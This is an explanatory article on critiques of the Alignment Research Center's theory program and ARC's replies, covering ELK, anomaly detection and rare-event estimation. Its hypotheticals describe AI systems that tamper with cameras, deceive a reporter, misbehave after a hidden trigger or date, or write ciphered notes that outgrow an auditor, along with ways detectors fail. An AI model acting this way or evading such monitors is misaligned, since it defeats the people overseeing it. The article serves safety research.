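# Criticisms of the Alignment Research Center's theoretical approach, and ARC's assessments of its own progress

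## What ARC's theory program is trying to do

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. Its stated mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests, which means training powerful models to be helpful and honest when they could instead learn to manipulate and deceive. Most researchers on this problem experiment on existing models, but ARC's theory group works largely with mathematics and looks for training methods that would still work on far more capable systems.

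The program's critics include former ARC staff, researchers who prefer experiments, and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older theory group in Berkeley. Much of the disagreement is about a few ideas that developed from one another between 2021 and 2026.

### The worst-case method

In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he most wants to avoid an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. Whether a typical technique prevents this depends on unsettled facts about neural networks, such as what they learn, how they generalize and how they change as they grow. He would like a method that works however those facts turn out. He also wants it to be competitive, so that a developer who uses it does not fall far behind one who does not.

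In practice this becomes a game between two players, whom *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls the builder and the breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker tries to describe a case in which it produces a bad model. The case has to be plausible, but it need not be likely or resemble any existing model. If the breaker finds one, the builder repairs the strategy or throws it out, and the game starts again.

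The breaker only needs a story of how an idea could fail, so the players can reject most ideas without writing any code. ARC acknowledges that the method may completely miss strategies that work by exploiting some structure realistic models happen to have.

### The diamond in the vault

The game's best-known subject is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Christiano, Cotra and Xu's name for the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including when its visible outputs hide the truth. The standard illustration is a diamond in a vault full of cameras. A developer trains a model to predict what the cameras will show, then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others end with the diamond gone and a photograph of it taped over the lens. The footage is the same in both cases, but a model has to keep track of what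 happens in the vault to predict footage well, so the difference should exist somewhere in its internal state.

An obvious strategy is to attach a second output, a "reporter", to the model and train it to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" using labels from people who watch the footage. But two different reporters fit those labels. One, the direct translator, expresses what the model has computed about the diamond in human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Training doesn't favor either one when the labelers are right, because both give the same answer, but the human simulator scores better when the labelers are wrong.

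The builder tries again, and Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) recounts several of the later rounds. In one, a skilled operator stages thefts herself, including some that would fool any observer, and labels each with what really happened. A reporter that simulates a fooled observer now gets those cases wrong. The breaker replies that the reporter can instead simulate the operator, including the tricks she is likely to think of. It then matches the direct translator on every case she can label, and fails only on tricks beyond her ability, for which no labels exist.

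In another round, the builder penalizes complicated reporters, reasoning that the model has already located the diamond, so translating its answer should be simpler than simulating a whole human mind. The breaker supposes a model that reasons in terms of individual atoms. Identifying "the diamond" among those atoms could require a more complicated reporter than imitating a person would, and the penalty would then favor the wrong reporter. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

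The report considered about a dozen strategies and found none fully satisfactory. ARC then invited outsiders to submit their own. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample so far, even if the breaker could defeat it with a new one.

### From reports to reasons

By late 2022 Christiano had a different approach. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, he starts from how peculiar the model's prediction is. It is a pattern of millions of pixels in which a diamond looks like the same object from different camera angles and from one frame to the next. Something about the model must account for such a specific pattern. One explanation is that training fitted the model to reality, where diamonds stay put. There should also be an explanation in terms of the finished weights and the inputs alone, since they determine everything the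 model does.

That explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture doesn't change. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms changed. The picture is now stable because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation also fails if there is a photograph over the lens, but at an earlier step, because the light no longer comes from the diamond.

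Christiano argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but replacing the diamond is a very large disturbance that happens to leave everything as it was. If a robber does something and the diamond still appears for the normal reason, it seems fair to say the robber has not stolen it.

This approach avoids the contest between the two reporters. The developer needs a set of training examples in which the diamond on camera is real, an explanation of why the model predicts it there, and a way to check whether the explanation covers a new case. Nobody has to label tampering that people cannot recognize, or locate the concept "diamond" inside the model. The difficulty is now in defining "explanation", and ARC had no adequate definition in 2022.

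### Heuristic explanations and the no-coincidence principle

A mathematical proof would be the most secure kind of explanation, but ARC did not expect anyone to prove that a complex model's weights give rise to stable objects. It instead proposed heuristic explanations, or heuristic arguments, which are formal but unproved accounts of why a computation behaves as it does. They are weaker than proofs but meant to be exact enough for a computer to use.

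Number theory has many informal examples. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. It was unproven when ARC (2026) used it as an illustration in a June post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, but a short argument supports it. By the prime number theorem, numbers near n are prime with a frequency of about 1/ln n. If the primality of n and the primality of n + 2 are independent, both are prime with a frequency of about 1/(ln n)², or roughly one number in 430 near one billion. The sum of these frequencies over all n grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many twin primes.

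The presumption of independence is not quite true, and the same argument can go badly wrong. Applied to n and n + 1, it predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Once the argument accounts for this, it no longer predicts infinitely many pairs. Accounting for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on raises the twin prime estimate by about a third, but the argument still predicts infinitely many twin primes.

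ARC is betting that all such failures are like this one. The no-coincidence principle is its conjecture that every surprising mathematical or computational fact has an explanation not much longer than its statement. For example, if there were only finitely many twin primes, the principle implies that there would be a reason. ARC's second example is a random circuit that shuffles all possible strings of N bits. There are (2^N)! ways to shuffle them, so the chance that the circuit leaves every string where it was is about 1 in (2^N)!. If somebody finds a circuit that does this, its wiring should contain the reason, for instance that the second half undoes the first.

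A trained neural network is a surprising object in the same sense, since random weights would almost never predict a diamond on camera. The principle is so important to ARC because of the worst-case method. If some behaviors had no explanation, the breaker could always choose one of them. The principle is unproved, and a former ARC researcher has raised doubts about it.

### What the explanations are for

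ARC had two main uses in mind. One was mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which generalizes the diamond test by flagging cases in which a model gives a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. In ARC's setup, f is a function that runs the model and scores one property of the output, such as whether the diamond looks safe. On a trusted set of examples, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to find how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the causes that produced the variation in the trusted set, and how much from something new. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, MAD looks for unusual processing, so an unusual input that the model handles in the usual way should pass.

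For ELK, the abnormal reason is tampering. MAD would also apply to scheming, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, asked ARC's Mark Xu about a hard case, an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and otherwise tries to take over. He asked why day 50 would count as an anomaly when the AI runs the same check each time.

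Xu's answer was to examine the explanation for the AI's good behavior in training. If training covered only the first 40 days, any such explanation must include the step "the check always found that it was earlier than day 50". That step is false on day 50, so the detector can raise an alarm without knowing what the AI is about to do. Xu granted that the same rule would raise alarms over harmless novelties, such as the first time a model encounters the year 2024. If new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones, false alarms should be rare, at a rate of around one in a million with a million trusted examples. That bound doesn't hold when the world changes after training, and Xu had only an informal hope that a model applying familiar reasoning to new facts would not trigger an alarm.

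Low probability estimation (LPE), which addresses scheming more directly, means estimating how often a model does something too rare to turn up in a feasible number of test runs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, written by a visitor with a background in statistical physics, gives a numerical example. Testing on random inputs might show that a model does something terrible on at most one input in a million. That is far too often for a system that billions of people will use for years. No test could be large enough to establish a rate of 10⁻³⁰. But suppose an analysis of the model shows that catastrophe requires three conditions, that each holds with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, and that they are reasonably independent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate below 10⁻³⁰. The developer could then train the model to lower this estimate further, without ever having seen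 the model fail.

LPE helps less with ELK because it requires a catastrophe detector, a possibly slow system that judges whether a given output is catastrophic. A detector that relied on the cameras would not flag the photograph placed over the lens as catastrophic.

### How the plan differs from ordinary interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also try to explain networks from the inside, by looking for parts whose function a person can state. One well-known example, the induction head, is a small circuit that predicts B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. A person reads the explanation and decides what to conclude from it.

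ARC's explanations are meant for an algorithm, which uses them to compute an estimate or check a new case, so people don't need to be able to understand them. The explanations don't have to be short either. The no-coincidence principle limits an explanation to roughly the length of the statement of the fact it explains. For a neural network, that statement includes all the weights, so an explanation could be about as large as the model.

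Interpretability researchers usually study a network after training, which ARC thinks is hopeless in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what running it would show. If a model's weights ended up scrambled this way, analyzing the finished model would reveal nothing more than running it would. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights. A procedure then uses this record as advice to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior, and the developer trains the model to lower that estimate.

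### How the program developed

Christiano came from OpenAI, where he had run the language model alignment team. ARC published the ELK report on December 14, 2021, and spent much of 2022 trying to define heuristic arguments, work that led to the paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. ARC also housed a team that evaluated AI models. The team was originally called ARC Evals and later separated from ARC to become METR, according to METR's *Paul Christiano* page.

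In 2024 Christiano left for the US government. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* page lists him as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models. While he was away, the theory group shifted its immediate focus away from MAD. From about spring 2025, it concentrated on estimating a network's average behavior from its weights at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of compute. The group calls this goal the matching sampling principle.

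Christiano returned in 2026, and ARC lists him as both executive director and a full-time researcher. He had also recently joined OpenAI's board when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him that November (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

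## Objections from MIRI-aligned thinkers and from empirical researchers

Outside critics have faulted ARC's theory work for opposite reasons. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI in 2022, argued that ELK depends too much on AI systems continuing to gain their abilities through ordinary training. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, complained in 2023 that ARC's research had too little to do with real AI systems.

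### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI systems start to work very well in areas far beyond their training. They could then reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, have. He expects their abilities, but not their alignment, to carry over to these areas. He usually compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced a species that invented birth control.

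His next post, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022), asked whether existing research plans would help with this problem. Soares wrote the part on ELK as a dialogue with an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, because Christiano had been on vacation when Soares last tried to understand ELK. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals in important ways.

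In the plan he describes, developers train a reporter, or "ELK head", alongside the AI. The reporter reveals when the AI starts to contemplate deception. An adversarial system uses that information to elicit the bad behavior during training, where gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps, can remove it. The plan rests on the hope that gradient descent can decode anything it can create.

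Soares doubts that an AI's decisive gains will come from gradient descent. Humans became technologically powerful by accumulating cultural knowledge, while their genes hardly changed. If an AI improves similarly, developers may have no quick way to expose its new bad behavior to training.

He also expects the AI's concepts to develop beyond what the reporter can interpret. He imagines someone scanning mammals' brains throughout their evolution, using tools built to decode the visual cortex. The tools work well up to the primates, but once one species invents language and abstract mathematics, they reveal little about its thoughts on topology.

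A reporter that kept up would need to understand an alien mind, which probably takes a lot of capability. Soares thinks that capability might exist only in systems that have been through the sharp left turn. The developers would then have to keep the reporter honest through its own sharp left turn, which is the problem they started with. He concluded that ELK assumes the hard part away and listed it with at least eight other approaches that either do the same or try to avoid the problem.

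### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied in the comments under Soares's post, mainly objecting that it was vague. Soares had written that AI systems would slide into a "capabilities well". Christiano asked what happens in the well, why it would be harder to handle than ordinary training, and which alignment methods would fail there.

He wrote that ARC regularly described specific ways an ability could extend far beyond training. A model might have an accurate causal picture of the world, reason in longer chains from true premises, or keep learning by trial and error after deployment. For each case, ARC asked whether a proposed alignment method would extend equally far, and added any gap to its list of problems.

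Christiano then gave his own examples of abilities that might not come directly from gradient descent. In one, a trained model runs its own search for good plans or hypotheses. Developers can't apply their alignment method directly to this search because it happens inside the model, so training has to teach the model to align the search. For this to work, training must favor an aligned search over an unaligned one, and the aligned search must be nearly as easy to learn. Christiano tentatively thought ARC's ideas would meet the first requirement if they worked at all. He found the second hard to discuss before ARC had a more definite method, but saw no reason in principle why it couldn't be met.

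In another example, patterns of thought compete inside the model, and the ones that gain influence take over whether or not they serve its goals. ARC might treat this like any other internal search. Alternatively, developers could run an explicit search powerful enough to outdo the hidden competition. Christiano called this tough but not obviously impossible.

His last two examples were a model that reasons about how to think better and one that deploys new algorithms with alignment problems of their own. He argued that a model that had been aligned up to that point would try to stay aligned, and would work on the new problems much as future human researchers would. That seems reasonable if the model is still aligned by then, but Soares predicts that it won't be.

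To address the worry that a model's concepts would outgrow the reporter, ARC usually considered a single step of gradient descent. Given a reporter that works before the step, the task is to find one that works after it. The reporter would then change along with the model and never have to interpret a fully trained model with unfamiliar concepts from scratch. Soares seemed to Christiano to be saying only that ELK might be unsolvable, or repeating his point about gains from outside gradient descent.

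### Where the exchange stopped

Soares does not appear to have answered Christiano in the thread, but John Wentworth did. Soares had praised Wentworth's research on how minds form concepts as an attempt on the real problem. Wentworth objected that stating a problem concretely can be the hardest part of solving it. In such cases, he argued, a researcher who works only on difficulties that are already clear will fail, and will also miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

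Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant that a critic should be able to give examples of a difficulty and show how it defeats particular proposals, not that the difficulty had to be formalized. Deceptive models and mismatches between human and machine concepts qualify. He knew of no alignment strategy that survived all such difficulties and then failed because of a sharp left turn. He compared Wentworth's objection about dangers nobody has thought of to telling a cryptographer not to bother with a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard, though he admitted that this was not a fair summary of Wentworth's view. Wentworth basically accepted this reply, although elsewhere in the thread he called Christiano's approach suboptimal because it ignored useful evidence.

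Commenters on ARC's side did not fully agree about what ELK was for. One, writing as a member of the project, said that ELK wasn't intended to address the sharp left turn. The commenter said it was meant to help with a problem that would arise even if abilities grew smoothly with each training step: the tasks on which developers can now train a powerful AI would teach it to disempower people. Another commenter replied that they thought the sharp left turn did matter, because a reporter could fail when questions go beyond what humans can answer. They suspected that the main disagreement with Soares was already present at that point.

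Another commenter described a case of the kind Christiano had asked for. In it, a language model with fixed weights can read and write files. It records hypotheses, tests them, notes what worked and uses the notes to write better prompts for itself, perhaps in a cipher of its own. The whole system becomes more capable without further gradient descent, and an auditor whose weights are also fixed falls behind.

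The case is also a problem for ARC's later plans. ARC hopes to build its explanations by recording structure as it enters a model's weights, but these notes never enter the weights. ARC could treat the notes as part of the model's input, but it would then need to estimate the model's behavior across all the notes the model might write for itself. Soares's worry about unreadable concepts seems less serious for a heuristic explanation than for a reporter, because an algorithm could use the explanation without translating the model's concepts into human ones. His post does not discuss heuristic explanations. ARC was already working on them in July 2022, according to Christiano in the thread, but had not yet published its main writing on the subject.

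Some of the people Soares criticized doubted his premise. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, wrote that he considered a sharp left turn unlikely and didn't usually work on it. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, weighs Soares's claim against the opposite claim that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems will be and how closely people will supervise them, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

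### The case for experiments

Aschenbrenner criticized ARC's approach in a 2023 essay on the state of alignment research. He respected Christiano and thought ELK was a useful contribution, but he described the work on heuristic arguments as "galaxy-brained math proofs". That description was a little loose, since heuristic arguments are not proofs. He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, intuition and crude tricks that happened to work, and he expected alignment to go the same way.

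He was not satisfied with the experimental work either. The leading labs planned to improve their existing methods step by step and then have AI systems help with the research. He thought this might succeed but relied too much on improvisation to be the main plan. He wanted researchers to use theory to pick methods that might still work on superhuman systems, and then test them on current models. His example was a technique for detecting whether a model is being honest without relying on human judgments of which answers are true.

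Stuart Armstrong, who works on extending an AI's goals to unfamiliar situations, had reached a similar view about his own field. In an email that Soares quotes, Armstrong wrote that philosophy and mathematics had been useful but had at least temporarily run their course, and that practical experiments now seemed necessary. His team was training image classifiers to notice when their training labels fit more than one rule. Soares thought this worth doing but couldn't see how it would help direct an AI after a sharp left turn. He also expected experiments to give little further warning of the problem.

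Deep learning's track record is a good reason to expect experiments to matter, but it applies only partly to ELK. A researcher who tries a new technique on an image classifier can measure within days whether the classifier makes fewer mistakes. ELK is about cases in which people cannot tell whether the AI's answer is right, so they cannot measure mistakes this way. Aschenbrenner recognized this difficulty, since he thought human supervision would fail for superhuman models. Experimenters can get around it only by building a setting in which they know the right answers but withhold them from the method under test.

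### Estimating rare outputs

ARC ran an experiment of this kind on low probability estimation, described in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The researchers fed random text from eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish word fragments and Python code, to three small transformer language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token, or piece of text, as the most likely next one.

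To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs from each source. For each model and source, they then picked 256 tokens that came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 (2¹⁶) times. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target token and would report a frequency of zero.

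Importance sampling avoids this by drawing more of the inputs likely to produce the output, then correcting for their overrepresentation. Suppose a model outputs a certain token only when each of the last two input tokens has one particular value, and each value has an independent probability of 1 in 1,000. The output then has a probability of one in a million. A tester could instead draw inputs in which each value appears half the time, so that a quarter of them trigger the output. Each value is then 500 times as common as in the original distribution, so each success counts for only 1/500 × 1/500, or four millionths. A quarter of four millionths is one millionth, the correct probability. Wu and Hilton's two versions found inputs likely to produce the target by using the model's gradients, which show how changing an input token would affect the output.

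Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), the method that drew on ARC's theory, runs the model on ordinary random text instead of searching for such inputs. It records the activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its final scores, and splits each set into two parts, one along a direction that favors the target token and one containing everything else. It then assumes the two parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs could yield about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the fraction of these combinations that would produce the target.

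QLD beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling generally did better than QLD. The pattern was the same on four text sources that Wu and Hilton had set aside until they finished developing their methods.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" argues for continued work on quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) and similar methods because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause a behavior in order to estimate its probability. If a model misbehaves only after a password that no search can guess, importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero. Training a model to lower that estimate is also much like standard adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. A method that needs no examples of failure could offer something adversarial training does not. But the experiment did not include a model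 with such a trigger, so it did not show that QLD would succeed on one.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Search can therefore fail even in very small models on random text. Because their scoring rule cannot handle an estimate of zero, Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's results with a curve fitted to the true frequencies, which a developer trying to estimate an unknown risk would not have.

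QLD's estimates tended to be too high. It makes its two parts uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y be x². The correlation between x and y is zero, although x determines y. A program that treated x and y as independent would pair x = 0 with y = 1 in two out of nine cases, though that pair never occurs. Parulekar and Liu suspect that unusually large activations cause similar errors in QLD.

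Their own method replaces the independence assumption with a series of easier estimates. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, creates variations on them and repeats. If one in ten passes at each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁸. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the best existing one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD could score better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Someone checking for catastrophes might prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but training against its estimates could waste effort on combinations that never occur.

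These results are fairly weak evidence about ARC's larger theory. QLD uses one idea from that theory, the presumption of independence, and only once, near the end of the network. It doesn't explain how the weights produce the activations. ARC expects a simple presumption of independence to fail until someone adds the missing structure, as when it wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime. QLD has no way to add that structure. The experiments do show that the simple version isn't enough, even for a four-layer model.

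### Looking for anomalies in "quirky" models

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI tested mechanistic anomaly detection on larger models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained "Bob". That rule sometimes gives the right answer anyway. The detector had to identify from the model's internal activity when the model was in "Bob" mode.

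In an earlier version of these datasets, a detector could succeed by noticing whether the name was Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They gave the detectors easy questions with four of the Alice-like names as examples of normal behavior, then tested them on hard questions with the other 12 names of each kind. Detection became harder on most tasks, sometimes much harder, which suggests that the earlier detectors had partly relied on the name.

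The team scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The results below are for detectors that had seen only normal examples, as would be true of any detector that had to catch a new kind of misbehavior the first time it occurred.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
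|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Logical relation between sentences | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks. Some of Llama's scores were low because it never properly learned the two modes for the sentence-relation task, which left little for a detector to find. But both models did learn the modes for the sentiment task, and the average detector still did no better than guessing. The city-population results are harder to interpret because the correct answers shifted from all "true" on the easy questions to all "false" on the hard ones.

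Detectors that could also use unlabeled test data did somewhat better, with the best averaging 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods might be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and tests.

Most of the detectors looked for activations that were statistically unusual compared with the normal examples. They did not check whether the usual explanation for an output still applied, so they could miss an output produced for a bad reason if its activations looked ordinary. Their successes and failures are therefore both weak evidence about Christiano's idea.

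Some detectors came closer to the proposal by estimating how much different parts of the model contributed to its answer. They performed worse overall but sometimes caught anomalies that the others missed. For the sentence-relation task on Mistral, one such detector scored 0.96, while the same statistical test applied to the raw activations scored 0.51. This is only one task on one model, but it suggests that knowing how a model reached its answer can reveal anomalies that its activations alone do not.

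## A former ARC researcher's objections and ARC's answers

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025. He left because he had come to doubt that the plan could work, and later that year he published three posts explaining why. By then he worked at the European AI Office, but he wrote in a personal capacity. He gives the full plan a roughly 0% chance of success and reports that his former colleagues usually gave it 10–20%.

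While at ARC, Matolcsi volunteered to write public accounts of its plans, but he kept putting it off because he couldn't describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He warns that he never fully understood their thinking, so his posts may misrepresent it, and some problems he calls unsolved may have proposed solutions that he didn't understand. ARC still recommended the posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its plans.

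Some of his objections are that a step may be impossible, but more often he objects that ARC wants to build something enormous and has little idea what it would look like. He compares this to bridging the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another laying road in New York. He admits that his estimate of 0% may sound overconfident, and adds that with so much at stake, he would have stayed at ARC if it had been any higher. He still saw a decent chance that the research would produce a useful technique along the way.

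### Doubts about the no-coincidence principle

ARC's plan needs an automated search that finds explanations while the model trains. A loss function scores each candidate explanation, and the search tries to improve the score. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls finding explanations the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because there is no simple reason to expect it to be feasible. The search also has to begin when training does. Matolcsi understood ARC to think that it could be fatal to the plan if a lab wanted only to fine-tune a model it already had.

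The search can succeed only if the explanations exist, and under the no-coincidence principle they do. Matolcsi thinks the principle is dubious but somewhat plausible. He and his colleagues tested it on famous theorems and conjectures, and nearly always found a heuristic argument roughly as simple as the statement. He had doubts about two of the theorems, and the team found no simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture.

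The conjecture is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A four-by-four example has the rows + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − +. Matolcsi says mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true. But the kind of argument that works for twin primes suggests it is false. If each pair of rows had an independent chance of agreeing in half its positions, large grids of this kind would almost certainly not exist.

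ARC therefore has to believe that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. Matolcsi thought this was an awkward belief for an alignment plan to depend on. Someone may still find the explanation, so his objection doesn't refute ARC's view. It is also unclear what would refute it, because ARC has no formal language for heuristic arguments and no definition of their simplicity.

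In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that the principle is very likely true, because people have eventually understood nearly every surprising computation they have studied. He is much less sure that explaining a behavior takes little more effort than finding it. Mathematicians have managed this for phenomena they found by hand, but gradient descent finds far more complex ones.

### Facts with no explanation inside the model

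Matolcsi worries most about facts that a model simply learned. Given "Barack", GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues with "Obama". The reason is American political history, which the network does not contain, so an explanation of the network has to take the fact as given. ARC calls such a fact an empirical regularity.

ARC needs a way for explanations to take some empirical regularities as given but not others. Suppose a model behaves well in every test in which the prompt asks it to. An explanation that took this as given would reveal nothing about whether the model was scheming. Matolcsi noticed that the team often postponed its hardest questions until it could deal with empirical regularities, and he came to think this was where the project would probably fail.

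A model's success can also depend on things outside it. If it solves problems with a Python interpreter, a full explanation of its success has to include why the interpreter works, and if it searches the web, the explanation has to include what is on the web. ARC answered at the time that an explanation needs to contain only as much information about the world as the model does. Matolcsi couldn't reconcile this with ARC's aim of explaining how often the model actually succeeds, rather than how often it predicts it will.

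Other agents make this harder. A shopper expects to find food in a store because competent people have the job of stocking it, even if the shopper doesn't know where they get the food. An explanation of the diamond example may also need to reason from an agent's competence and goals. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that tapes a photograph over the lens.

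### Deciding what to explain

In 2025 ARC hoped to avoid drawing a sharp line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. The search for explanations would have a fixed budget, set as a percentage of the model's training compute, and its loss function would favor the most important ones. By the time the budget ran out, the search should have explained everything that could hide deception. Matolcsi calls the problem of directing the budget this way "capacity allocation."

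He imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. The search might therefore use its compute to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned. There is no limit to discoveries like this, so the search could take far more compute than training and still never find the scheming. Restricting the search to the model's own reasoning wouldn't solve the problem, because a model, like a person, may have habits of thought that it can't explain.

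One commenter who defended ARC's approach replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells gradient descent which facts to memorize and which to derive from general rules, but it finds a workable balance by lowering the loss. A search that made the same choices would take "Obama" as given because the model does, but not deception, because a deceptive model reasons its way to its behavior. Someone responded that training has an easier job because it only has to produce a model that performs well. The search has to explain scheming even if scheming doesn't affect performance, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect it.

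ARC also considered working backward from a catastrophe detector, so that the search would explain only the parts of the model that affect the detector's output. The detector could be a weaker, trusted model that spends a long time evaluating each action. Matolcsi knew of no way to trace the output back through the model, and in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second of his posts, he used chess to show why this seemed infeasible in the worst case. A fast neural network and a program that searches every continuation may often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the network's activations to steps in the program's search.

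### Replies from Hilton and Christiano

Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, replied under the first post. He placed his hopes in an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that ARC could convincingly apply to neural networks. He thought the framework would probably be useful for something even if the plans for MAD and LPE had to change. Matolcsi answered that empirical regularities would be a problem for this goal too.

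After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed that no realistic alignment application can avoid them, because any model that poses a realistic alignment problem will have learned from real-world data. He knew of only one possible exception, estimating how often a model causes a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and he did not find it compelling. A neural network could supply such inputs, but it would also have learned from real data, so ARC would have to explain it too. Hilton still thought the problem would be easier once ARC had a workable notion of heuristic explanation, but he now favored working on both in parallel to some extent.

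Christiano replied in 2026, after his return, with a substantially different plan. ARC had earlier expected to treat some logical facts, such as "a queen is worth nine pawns", as empirical regularities. That was worrying, because "the model tells the truth" might then count as one too. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For example, it should be possible to work out how much losing a queen reduces a chess model's chance of winning against a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing out a batch of games. ARC would take as given only facts about data from an unknown source.

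Explanations would also no longer need capacity allocation, so nobody would have to choose in advance which behaviors to explain. ARC used to imagine an estimator G(X|π), which estimates a quantity X using an explanation π. It now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X|π), where m is the available compute. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, π would have roughly a trillion parameters and would capture all the structure the network had learned. The same π should help answer any typical question about the network, although a very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice. π leaves out the endless unstructured details, and the estimator captures more of them as m grows.

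Christiano would solve the problem of where to stop by preferring simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny set of the model's parameters, while "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself. The latter could be true of the data if something removed every input on which the model would misbehave, but no reasonable learning method would adopt that hypothesis. The search would instead have to learn simpler facts about the data and derive the model's good behavior from those facts and the model's weights.

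This plan uses samples to learn about the data but not about the model. ARC's reason is that gradient descent has optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized nature to do so. In a simple example, the model squares its input, and the inputs follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. A developer can estimate the mean from T samples, then calculate the model's average output over the resulting curve. If the true mean is 1, this method has an expected squared error of about 4/T, compared with 6/T for averaging the model's outputs on the samples.

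ARC's justification seems weaker when the data comes from people or other AI systems, who may well be trying to fool someone. A related worry is that an AI might build another AI to do its job, and Christiano agrees that the new system might not be aligned. ARC's plan doesn't guarantee that it will be, but would give AI researchers the same alignment methods as human researchers.

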